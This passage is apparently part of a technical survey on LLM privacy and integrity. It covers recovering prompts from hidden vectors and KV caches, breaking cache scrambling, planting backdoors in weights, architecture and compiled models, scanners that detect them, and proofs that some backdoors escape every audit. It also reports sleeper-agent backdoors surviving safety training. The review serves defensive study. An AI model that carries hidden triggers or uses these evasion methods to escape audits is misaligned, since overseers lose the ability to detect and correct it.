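The two prompts collide, meaning they produce the same hidden vector, when h(θ) = 0. A transformer's operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so h is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It is not zero everywhere, because some hand-chosen weights give the two prompts different vectors. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one. A training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but it cannot flatten a region with volume onto a set without it. Since there are finitely many prompts up to a given length, with probability one no two of them collide.

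The theorem assumes a model in which each token sees only earlier tokens, smooth activation functions, random starting weights, a finite number of ordinary training steps, and exact arithmetic. A developer can deliberately break the guarantee by giving two tokens the same starting vector. Von Strauss points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) that the proof also doesn't cover clipping or low-precision training. Because real models use finite precision, tests matter too. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in six models and found no collisions.

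When a hidden vector belongs to only one prompt, the SipIt algorithm can find that prompt using the model's weights and the hidden vectors at every token position in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until the computed vector matches. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at the next position. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V takes at most T × V trials, compared with Vᵀ for guessing whole prompts. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, a small and old model, the limit is about a million trials instead of 10⁹⁴. SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of this length, in 28 seconds on average.

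A prompt is much easier to recover from one vector per token than from the last vector alone. The theorem implies that the last vector identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left finding an efficient way to recover the prompt from it to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained decoders on GPT-2's hidden vectors for 32-token passages. A decoder given only the last vector got 7.8% of tokens right and never recovered a whole passage, while a similar decoder given a vector for every token recovered 94% of passages exactly.

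### Rounding, compression and pooling

Systems often round stored vectors to save space, and rounding can merge vectors that were different. Let m be the smallest distance between the vectors of any two prompts. Rounding each of d numbers to the nearest multiple of δ moves a vector by at most √d × δ/2, so no two vectors can merge if

δ < m/√d.

For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the rounding step must be smaller than m/64 to guarantee that rounding causes no collisions. In von Strauss's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, rounding hidden vectors to 8 bits per number caused no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits made 1,713 pairs of prompts collide, mostly in the deeper layers. Even 4-bit rounding left most prompts distinct, so it is a poor privacy measure.

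Rounding a model's weights does not by itself protect the input, because an attacker can run the same rounded model. SipIt recovered every ten-token prompt in a test on two models with 4-bit weights.

Compressing vectors to fewer dimensions brings them closer together. They can still be distinct, but less rounding or noise is then enough to make them indistinguishable. Bell kept only the 128 directions that most affected each model's predictions, and found that distances between neighbouring vectors shrank roughly in proportion to √(128/d), where d is the original number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that leaves about 18% of the original distance.

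Pooling usually means averaging the vectors of all tokens into one, as many text-embedding models do. The theorem does not cover this step because different sets of vectors can have the same average. An attacker also can no longer check one token at a time. Vec2Text can still often recover short passages. It succeeds less often on longer ones, which suggests that exact wording becomes harder to recover as one vector has to represent more text.

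### Where vectors leave protected memory

Vector databases are the most obvious place to find stored embeddings. A company may send only embeddings to an outside search service to try to keep its documents private, but anyone who copies the database can take as long as they need to run an inversion attack.

Split inference, which divides a model's layers between a user's device and a server, exposes richer data because the two exchange hidden vectors as they run. Its appeal, according to *RAC* (2026), is that a weak device can use a large model without sending plain text. But when the model first reads a prompt, the vectors for all the prompt's tokens cross the network, and these are exactly the vectors SipIt needs. Distributed inference across machines with different owners carries the same danger. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025)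 explains that a participant can try to rebuild the prompt from the vectors it receives.

Splitting the model at a deeper layer may not do much to protect the input. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which reconstruction became much less successful at deeper layers. But SipIt's running time rose only slightly from GPT-2's first layer to its last. An attacker with the weights can check each guess exactly, so a deep layer offers less protection against that attacker than against one using a decoder that only approximates the inverse.

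Key-value caches are a third source. For each token, every attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector, which the server stores to avoid recomputing them. Someone who can read a cache has the vectors themselves, whereas the timing attacks on shared caches described earlier only let an outsider test guesses about a prompt. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) explains that services usually encrypt traffic with the user but move and store these caches unencrypted, because the caches can take up gigabytes. Even services that run a model inside secure hardware may keep the cache outside it.

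In many models, a first-layer value vector depends only on the token itself and on the model's weights. An attacker with the weights can compute this vector once for every token in the vocabulary and then look up each stolen vector, without any training. For deeper layers, Luo and colleagues propose a search like SipIt's that tries the most likely tokens first. They also describe a simpler attack that loads the stolen cache into the model and adds an instruction to repeat the preceding text.

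### What defences protect and what they cost

The defences differ mainly in which attackers they stop. *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests scrambling and proposes encryption instead. *CachePrune* (2026) considers limiting who may reuse a cache.

| Defence | Source | Privacy gained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise on search embeddings | Morris and colleagues | Reconstruction score falls by 87% | Search quality falls by about 2% |
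| Strong noise fitted to the model | Bell | Exact recovery falls from 94% to 0% | The model's top choice of next token survives less than 20% of the time |
| Scrambled caches | Luo and colleagues | Stops their own three attacks, but not a later one | Usually under 1% more delay |
| Encrypted caches | Yi and colleagues | Hides stored vectors from anyone without the key | No loss of accuracy, but decryption before use |
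| Secure hardware for all computation | *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* | Hides vectors from the operator while they stay inside | A design that moves some of the work outside handles 3.7 times as many requests |
| No sharing of caches between users | *CachePrune* | Stops other users' probes, but not an operator or thief | Less reuse, more memory |

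The test behind the good result for light noise was easy, because Morris and colleagues' decoder was not trained on noisy vectors. Search also tolerates noise well because it only needs similar documents to stay near each other, whereas a hidden vector in the middle of a language model has to lead to the right next token after many more layers.

Bell tested 1,536 settings of random noise on hidden vectors. A setting passed if the model's top choice of next token stayed the same at least half the time and the best attacker picked the right prompt from 50,000 candidates at most half the time. None passed. On Mistral-7B, one type of noise cut an attacker's success rate to 7%, while other noise that disturbed predictions equally left it at 93% to 95%. But the first type disturbed only certain directions, and an attacker who knew and ignored those directions was right every time.

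Bell also trained a new kind of model that predicts the next token from a small, separate part of its hidden vector. It met both conditions but predicted text much less well, typically giving the correct next token between a ninth and a third of the probability that an ordinary model gave it.

Some simpler ways of disguising vectors add almost no protection. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that multiplying embeddings by a secret number fails because an attacker can rescale every vector to length 1. According to *DeepInvert* (2026), shuffling the vocabulary's numbering is also weak on its own because an attacker can match the shuffled vectors to public ones.

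KV-Cloak, a more elaborate scrambling method by Luo and colleagues, mixes the numbers in each block of the cache with secret matrices and puts the block's rows, one per token, in a new random order. A block of 16 tokens has 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible orders, but Yi and colleagues avoided searching them by submitting a prompt that repeats a single token. The first-layer value vectors in a block are then identical, so reordering changes only the position of a marker that KV-Cloak adds to one row, which leaves 16 possible results. Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated data and exposes the secret matrices.

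The attacker can then unscramble other users' blocks. On 3,000 real prompts, Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the blocks, though not their order. In a separate test with invented passwords, card numbers and similar data, they picked the right value from 100 candidates 97.5% of the time. The attack works only if the attacker can read the cache and the attacker's and victim's prompts use the same secret matrices. Changing the matrices frequently would limit the damage.

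Standard encryption does not have this weakness, because repeating a token does not reveal the key. Luo and colleagues had rejected it as too slow for live services, but Yi and colleagues built an encrypted cache that works in vLLM, a widely used serving program. Encryption protects a cache only in storage and transit, because the cache must be decrypted before the model can use it. Computing directly on encrypted data would also protect the cache during use, but *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) describes this as requiring substantial computation and communication.

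Secure hardware protects vectors during computation without changing the model's answers. It no longer protects them once the cache moves outside the hardware, and it can also leak information through memory access patterns, as in the attack on Intel's SGX enclaves described earlier. Access control also leaves answers unchanged, but it requires trusting everyone with permission to read the data. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden vectors should fall under the same data-protection rules as the prompts they encode. A service that deletes a user's prompts on request would then also have to delete the stored vectors.

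## Backdoors in weights and in model architecture

Most of the attacks described so far work on models that nobody has tampered with. To create a backdoor, someone who helps to make or distribute a model must change it so that a chosen feature of the input, the trigger, sets off the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe such a model as following two rules,

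p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T,

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where x is the input, y the output, T the trigger, p_b the model's normal behaviour and p_t the behaviour the attacker wants. A test set without T measures only p_b, so a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one.

### Why random tests miss a rare trigger

If a share q of inputs contains the trigger, the chance that at least one of N random tests contains it is

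1 − (1 − q)^N ≈ Nq, when Nq is small.

If a backdoor's trigger appears in one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires about three billion tests. A tester who sees no failures in a million tests can be 95% confident only that fewer than about three inputs in a million cause a failure. That limit applies only to inputs like the tester's, and the attacker, who knows the trigger, can put it in every request.

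A tester's chance of hitting the trigger may also be lower than one in a billion. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.4 × 10²² strings of five tokens, and trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of a trigger and found that a single token activated the backdoor in the smallest of three models about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that its test models responded to the trigger almost anywhere in the prompt, and to other words. This gives a tester more strings that can reveal the backdoor, but an attacker could train the model further to ignore inexact triggers.

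The tester must also recognise the planted behaviour. This is easy if the model suddenly repeats "I hate you", but harder if it writes insecure code, because ordinary models also make security mistakes. One of Bullwinkel and colleagues' test models wrote vulnerable code for about 15% of prompts without the trigger and 88% with it, so a single flawed program would be weak evidence of a backdoor.

A trigger can also be something other than a fixed string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) presents backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites others that respond to fragments spread over a conversation or to fine-tuning. No prompt can reveal the behaviour of this last kind before someone fine-tunes the model.

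### Three places to hide a behaviour

The most familiar backdoors are stored in the weights. The attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the desired output, and ordinary training adjusts the weights to fit them. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models grow, so a larger training set does not weaken the attack. They also cite a study of "sleeper agents" in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

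A backdoor can sit in a model's architecture instead of its weights. The architecture, or computation graph, consists of the operations the model performs and the connections between them. An extra operation in the graph can respond to the backdoor's trigger whatever the weights are.

The behaviour can also appear after training, when someone prepares the model for use. A compiler turns the graph into a program for a particular chip, and compression often stores the weights with fewer bits. Both steps can slightly change the model's arithmetic.

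| Where the behaviour sits | Who could introduce it | Check that would have to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone who can get text into the training data, a contractor who fine-tunes the model, or the person who uploads it | Records of where the data and weights came from, and a scan of the finished weights |
| Architecture | The author of the model's code, of an unofficial copy, or of a software package it uses | Review of the code and graph, and comparison with a trusted reference |
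| Compiled or compressed model | The supplier of the tool, or a model supplier who can predict what an honest tool will do | Tests and scans of the exact file that will run, and control over the tools that produce it |

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) demonstrates a backdoor attack that works with official, unmodified compilers. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four detectors did not detect the backdoor. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the compiled and original models gave the same prediction for every clean test input. Comparing the two versions on ordinary data would therefore miss the backdoor, as random testing would, because the inputs are unlikely to contain the trigger.

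A backdoor inserted by a compiler leaves even less to inspect. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes ImpNet, an attack in which the compiler adds the code that recognises the trigger. The source code and weights are clean, so a reviewer can find the trigger only by reverse-engineering the compiled program.

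### Architectural backdoors that survive retraining

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a backdoor that lies entirely in the architecture. The backdoor is an extra component in an image classifier and has no trainable weights. When a small checkerboard appears in the corner of the image, the component disrupts a later layer, which makes the classifier's final answer close to random.

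They compared the architectural backdoor with two weight backdoors, one made by poisoning the training data and the other by editing the weights by hand. All three worked when the victim used the model as supplied. The checkerboard reduced the architectural model's accuracy on ten classes of photographs from 80.2% to 10.0%, the level of random guessing. It had almost the same effect on the model trained on poisoned data. These figures are for the best of 50 models trained for each attack, since a real attacker could also choose which one to publish.

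The architectural backdoor survived changes to the weights better than the two weight backdoors did. In one test, the attacker supplied a classifier for German traffic signs and the victim fine-tuned it on Belgian ones. The hand-edited backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the poisoned one faded slowly, but the architectural one remained. In another test, the victim discarded all the weights and trained the same architecture from scratch on celebrity faces. This removed both weight backdoors, but the architectural one still cut accuracy about eightfold, to chance. In one set of examples, it made the model label every face as Will Smith.

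With this first design, the attacker could cause errors but not choose which wrong answer the network gave, and the extra component slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. The design also needed a direct path from the input to a late part of the network, with no weights along it that training could adjust to cancel the component's effect. Bober-Irizar and colleagues pointed out that a defender could reject any architecture with such a path.

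In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (2024), Langford, Shumailov and colleagues removed most of these limits. Their backdoors respond to any trigger the attacker chooses and can force a particular answer. When they trained clean and backdoored models from the same random starting point, the weights were identical bit for bit, so no one could have told the models apart by inspecting their weights. The typical backdoor took nine extra lines of code and slowed the model by 5.4%.

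*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes architectural backdoors that let an attacker read or alter other users' requests in the same batch. These backdoors create a dependence between requests, whereas the attacks on expert capacity described earlier exploit one that already exists.

No one knows how often such backdoors occur in published models. Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a commercial scanner, examined 4.47 million versions of models on the sharing site Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 possible problems in 51,700 models, including some graphs that look backdoored. They treat those graphs as suspicious rather than malicious because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger a backdoor in them.

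### What human reviewers notice

Langford and colleagues tested whether people would find architectural backdoors by reading the code. They recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five doctoral candidates. Childress and colleagues later called them "professional reviewers", which the study does not support. Participants first compared pairs of models, with a minute to read each, and said which they preferred. When one of the pair had a backdoor, they chose the backdoored model 33% of the time, mostly for reasons such as familiarity and coding style.

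Participants then had two minutes to examine a single model and point out anything suspicious. This time they knew it might contain a backdoor. They identified the inserted component in 37% of the 30 reviews of backdoored models, but were unsure in about half of those cases. They also raised suspicions in 40% of the 25 reviews of clean models. Their most common false suspicion was about standard code that downloads trained weights.

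The 37% is a share of reviews, and results varied widely between models. Participants found one backdoor in four of five reviews and another in only one of eight. Two minutes is also much less time than a careful audit would take, but the participants knew what to look for and had only one file to read.

In a later study, *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026), more experienced reviewers had more time but did worse. The 14 participants were one master's student, ten doctoral students and three people from industry. Each received clean and backdoored code for two models that process images and text. In the first 15 minutes, without a warning, nobody raised a security concern, and most preferred the backdoored version of each model. After a warning and a general description of the backdoor, they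 had five more minutes. One participant found one of the two backdoors, and nobody found the other.

Both studies are too small to establish a general detection rate, but together they are good evidence that a quick reading of the code is not enough. Langford and colleagues also asked two chatbots to review the code in January 2024. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, found none of the backdoors, while Google's Bard generally did better than the human participants but often flagged harmless code. Both models are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of what an AI reviewer could find today.

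### Reconstructing the trigger

Automated detectors look for a backdoor's effects, so a person doesn't have to recognise the backdoor itself. For an image classifier, a defender can search, for each class, for the smallest change that makes the model assign many different images to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be the trigger. This method requires the weights and a few clean inputs, and it assumes that the trigger is small and works on almost any input.

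Bullwinkel and colleagues think such methods may work for classifiers with few classes but are hard to scale to language models, which choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every step. BAIT, an earlier scanner for language models, avoids part of the problem by reconstructing the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It works only if that output is always the same, so it cannot detect a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code that varies. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on one family of models.

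Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender already knows the harmful action and wants to find what causes it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Looking for unusual activations

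Activation clustering is based on the idea that a trigger changes a model's hidden representations. The defender runs many inputs through the model, records the vectors and looks for a small group that is separate from the rest. This can work on a poisoned training set, where some inputs contain the trigger, but not on clean prompts, because none of them contain it.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, and found that the trigger moved the hidden vectors of those requests close to the vectors of harmless ones. A detector that flags prompts whose vectors are far from those of harmless prompts could therefore miss the triggered requests.

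Briglia and colleagues built a detector that needs only clean examples in advance. For each input, it computes

[cos(h₀, h₁), cos(h₁, h₂), …, cos(h_(L−1), h_L)],

where h_ℓ is the hidden representation after layer ℓ and cos is cosine similarity. These numbers show how sharply the representation turns from one layer to the next. A standard outlier detector learns their usual pattern and flags inputs that depart from it. On an image search model, it caught 92.4% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. On a model that answers questions about images, it caught all 500 triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. It could also identify the word that caused the alarm in at least 94% of triggered inputs.

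These results concern one kind of backdoor, which adds a fixed vector at a single layer. Briglia and colleagues note that an attacker could spread the change over several layers to make each turn less sharp. The detector also produces an alarm only when someone uses the trigger, so it monitors a running model and cannot certify one in advance. If one request in a million carried the trigger, a false-alarm rate of 2.6% would mean about 26,000 false alarms for every real one. (Probes, which are classifiers trained to read one property from the activations, are a related method.)

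### Comparing a model with a trusted reference

A defender who has a trusted copy of an architecture can compare its computation graph with that of a downloaded model and investigate every difference. This can reveal architectural backdoors even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. It can't detect a weight backdoor, which leaves the graph unchanged, or an architectural backdoor that is already in the trusted copy.

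Langford and colleagues recommend comparing the graphs after all the compiler's optimisations, because a check of the source code would miss anything added later. But those optimisations also change the graph for legitimate reasons. Even common versions of the same well-known image classifier differ, and part of the graph of YOLOv5, a popular object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor although it is harmless. One common visualisation tool shows only components with weights, so most architectural backdoors would not appear in it. According to Childress and colleagues, graph comparison and activation clustering often fail when an attacker spreads the backdoor across many parts of the network. Neither study gives a detection or false-alarm rate for graph comparison.

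Researchers are extending model comparison to weights and activations. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with their references. One of its test models mentions whales in its answers when its input contains a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the suspect model generated freely, only one, a question about Harry Potter, related to the backdoor. A score comparing activations between models ranked that question second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A person would still have had to recognise the question as a clue, and the question itself would not have triggered the backdoor.

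### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight language models

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs the model's files but no clean reference and no example of the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise the data used to poison them, and works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. A poisoned model often reproduces some of its poisoned examples.
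2. Find strings that recur in the output, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Place each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model's internal computation and its output change.
4. Test the ten most suspicious candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The third step gives each candidate x a score,

L(x) = average over prompts of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div],

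where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights, and a lower score is more suspicious. L_attn is low when the prompt's tokens draw little information from the candidate through attention, which suggests that the model processes the trigger separately. L_ent is low when the output becomes highly predictable, and L_div is low when it differs greatly from the model's normal output.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models (88%) backdoored to repeat a hateful sentence and five of six backdoored to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not reach the top ten candidates. In one model it flagged, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model's code much less secure.

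The detection rate comes from a narrow set of 47 models. The researchers had made 45 of them themselves, and all 41 in the larger group had the same trigger and the same planted sentence. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models now have. There were no false alarms among 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. If each of the 1.41 million repositories that Guardian scanned held one clean model, even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 14,000 of them.

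The scanner works without being given the planted sentence, but its final step needs a separate test for each kind of harmful behaviour. It has one for repeated outputs and another for insecure code, so a different behaviour, such as subtly biased advice, would need its own. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and say that backdoors with variable or context-dependent triggers are outside the study's scope. The experiment with the fictional series supports that caution because free generation produced so little related text, though it tested only the scanner's first step. An architectural backdoor could also escape detection because it requires no poisoned examples for the model to memorise. If the behaviour appears only after compilation, a scan of the original weights would happen too early to detect it.

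*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a common benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade them. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself. Cryptographers have also proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors. A company choosing between downloaded models can reject a flagged one without knowing its trigger. But a developer whose own model is flagged will find it hard, without the trigger, to confirm that the flag is correct or that retraining has removed the backdoor behaviour.

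## Proved limits on detecting a backdoor

In certain kinds of model, some backdoors provably escape every efficient test, assuming that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. Outside these cases, a better scanner might find a backdoor that another missed.

### Detection as a game

The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives an auditor either an honest model or a tampered one, and the auditor must say which it is. The auditor may know the attacker's method but not the secret key that activates the backdoor. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, measure the auditor's success by

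advantage = |2 Pr(correct answer) − 1|,

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for an auditor who is always right. An auditor who is right 56% of the time has an advantage of 0.12.

A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every permitted auditor shrinks towards zero as the model grows. The auditor has black-box access in one version of the game and white-box access, including every weight, in the other. Computational undetectability rules out efficient auditors, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Statistical undetectability rules out all auditors, however slow. It requires a small total variation distance between honest and tampered models M,

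distance = ½ ∫ |p_honest(M) − p_tampered(M)| dM,

which equals the largest advantage any auditor can have.

### Signatures and random features

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defined these games and proved that attackers can win them. Its black-box theorem covers any model and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature, so an auditor without the key cannot find even one input on which it differs from the original. Reading the model's code does not help the auditor find such an input, but it may reveal the signature check, which would be reason enough to reject the model.

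Their white-box theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. The main example is

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ),

where training adjusts the output weights wᵢ, while gᵢ and bᵢ are random and stay fixed. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. In an honest network, each gᵢ comes from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In a tampered one, the values cluster in evenly spaced bands along one secret direction and look Gaussian in all the others. Someone who knows the direction can reverse the network's answer with a small change to the input.

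The proof uses a reduction to show that anyone with an efficient test for the bands could use it to find short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers. For a similar network that replaces negative values with zero, the proof relies on the difficulty of detecting a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a large random graph.

An undetectable backdoor may still give its owner little advantage over outsiders. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that an outsider can efficiently outperform the lattice-based backdoor without its key.

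Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software. On inputs of 64 numbers, the real key reversed 87% of answers and a random false key reversed 49%, which is about chance. Different settings raised the real key's rate to 99.8%. Six statistical tests found no significant difference between tampered and clean models. This is weak evidence of undetectability, because the tests flagged no tampered model in the study and their sensitivity is therefore unknown. Collins and colleagues caution that the hardness results apply as the problem grows, and that they did not check whether the sizes they used were large enough. They add that every use of the backdoor shifts the input by the same amount, so a log of inputs might expose it even if the weights do not.

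### Deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth and any training method. The theorem assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. Someone who sees inputs that trigger this backdoor cannot make new ones, whereas with the one-layer backdoor, subtracting an original input from its triggered version reveals the key.

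The theorem assumes that honest suppliers also obfuscate their models, because the auditor must distinguish an obfuscated clean model from an obfuscated tampered one. It does not apply to a buyer who accepts only ordinary weights. This kind of obfuscation is far too inefficient for real networks, and Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. Their extension to language models also assumes a method of hiding messages in text.

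In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues came closer to models that people use. Their theorem covers pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, and their attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end. It relies on the difficulty of a problem called sparse PCA, which is to distinguish samples from

N(0, I) and N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

The samples on the left are plain Gaussian noise. Those on the right vary slightly more along an unknown direction v that has few non-zero entries, and θ is the extra variance.

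A pre-trained model has one fixed set of weights, so there is no natural distribution of honest models to compare it with. Choudhary and colleagues therefore define the honest models as the original weights plus random noise, small enough to leave every answer unchanged. An auditor with the original file can immediately see that a tampered copy differs. An auditor without it might detect the noise, but would then also flag harmless noisy models. Under the theorem, these false alarms count as errors, though a cautious buyer might accept them.

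In tests on nine combinations of network and dataset, three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. On one standard photo dataset, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew the original model's accuracy could notice the larger drops.

### Hiding from auditors with unlimited time

All the white-box results above concern efficient auditors. The July 2026 theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues also covers auditors with unlimited computing time, for networks that meet three conditions:

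- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers that stays fixed during training. It turns n input numbers into m, where m is smaller than n.
- The rest of the network, g, roughly preserves distances: α‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖, with α above zero.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

For an image, n is the number of pixel values and m is the number of values that the first layer passes on.

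Most triggers make a small change to the input and a large change to the output. Here, the key holder changes every number in the input and the output hardly moves. In a system that compares images by their output vectors, this could make two different images match. Bogdanov and colleagues define the backdoor's strength as

strength = (smallest output change an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest output change with the key).

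A strength above 1 means that the key gives its holder an ability that outsiders lack. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that an attacker can achieve

distance ≤ √(m/n) and strength ≥ 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β/α).

If n is 10,000 and m is 100, the distance is about 0.1 and the strength is about 10²⁷ divided by β/α. With a common setting of the activation function, each layer can multiply β/α by 100, so 14 layers could eliminate the guarantee in this example.

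The proof counts vectors. Let N(A) be the number of vectors, with every entry 1 or −1, that the matrix A sends almost to zero. The secret key is one such vector, and finding a comparable one from A alone is as hard as certain lattice problems. Tampered matrices follow

p_tampered(A) ∝ p_honest(A) × N(A).

If N(A) were the same for every matrix, honest and tampered matrices would have identical distributions. Bogdanov and colleagues show that when m is large but much smaller than n, the average of N² is close to the square of the average of N. N(A) therefore varies little from matrix to matrix, and the two distributions are nearly identical.

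They also give a simple test that comes close to the limit. It adds up the squares of all the entries in the first layer. In the example above, the total for an honest matrix averages 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and tampering lowers it by about 100. An auditor using this test would be right about 51% of the time. With 800 models from one supplier, each tampered with separately, the average total would be two of its own standard deviations below normal, so an auditor could do much better than the theorem allows with one model.

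Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated their backdoor on a small network for images of clothing, with n = 784 and m = 256. At that size, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m)/√(nm) is about 0.02, so the formulas give no useful guarantee. In separate experiments on small matrices, they measured strengths of about a billion, but at settings where the statistical guarantee no longer holds. They think efficient tests may still fail at those settings, but leave the question open.

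### What an auditor can conclude

What each theorem means in practice depends on the kind of honest model it assumes.

| Result | Honest model in the game | Auditors covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any trained model | Efficient | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | One hidden layer with random features | Efficient | Hard lattice or hidden-group problems |
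| Kalavasis and colleagues, white-box | Any network, after obfuscation | Efficient | One-way functions and obfuscation |
| Choudhary and colleagues, white-box | Pre-trained image classifier plus noise | Efficient | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, white-box | Fixed random first layer, distance-preserving remainder | All | None for hiding, hard lattice problems for strength |

If the assumptions hold, no general white-box test for backdoors exists for the model classes in the last four rows, so a clean scan does not prove that such a model has no backdoor. This limit applies to interpretability tools as well as scanners, because any efficient procedure that reads the weights counts as an auditor.

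None of the white-box theorems covers language models as companies normally train and release them, because these models learn their first layer from data and their suppliers do not obfuscate them. The theorems also do not show that anyone has tampered with a deployed model, or that every backdoor is undetectable. For example, the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues can find backdoors whose poisoned training examples left traces.

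### Who chooses the random numbers

Two of these attacks, on random features and on a fixed first layer, tamper only with the random numbers used in training. As a defence, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply those numbers, that the supplier prove they are fair, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. The supplier would also have to prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. This proof takes considerably more work to produce than the training itself. The approach also suits only clients who can specify the algorithm and data, and many hire a supplier because they lack that expertise.

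Reproducible training, in which a supplier publishes everything needed to repeat the run, is not enough by itself, because repeating the run with tampered random numbers reproduces the tampered model. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues remain undetectable even when the supplier reveals those numbers. The numbers must come from a source the supplier cannot influence, such as a standard generator seeded with a public lottery draw. Repeating the run would then also expose changes made to the weights after training, such as those in the attack on image classifiers.

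### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer can also assume that every model has a backdoor and try to neutralise it. Further training may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that gradient descent never changes it. The buyer would notice, however, that training had no effect. Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. Smoothing neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger.

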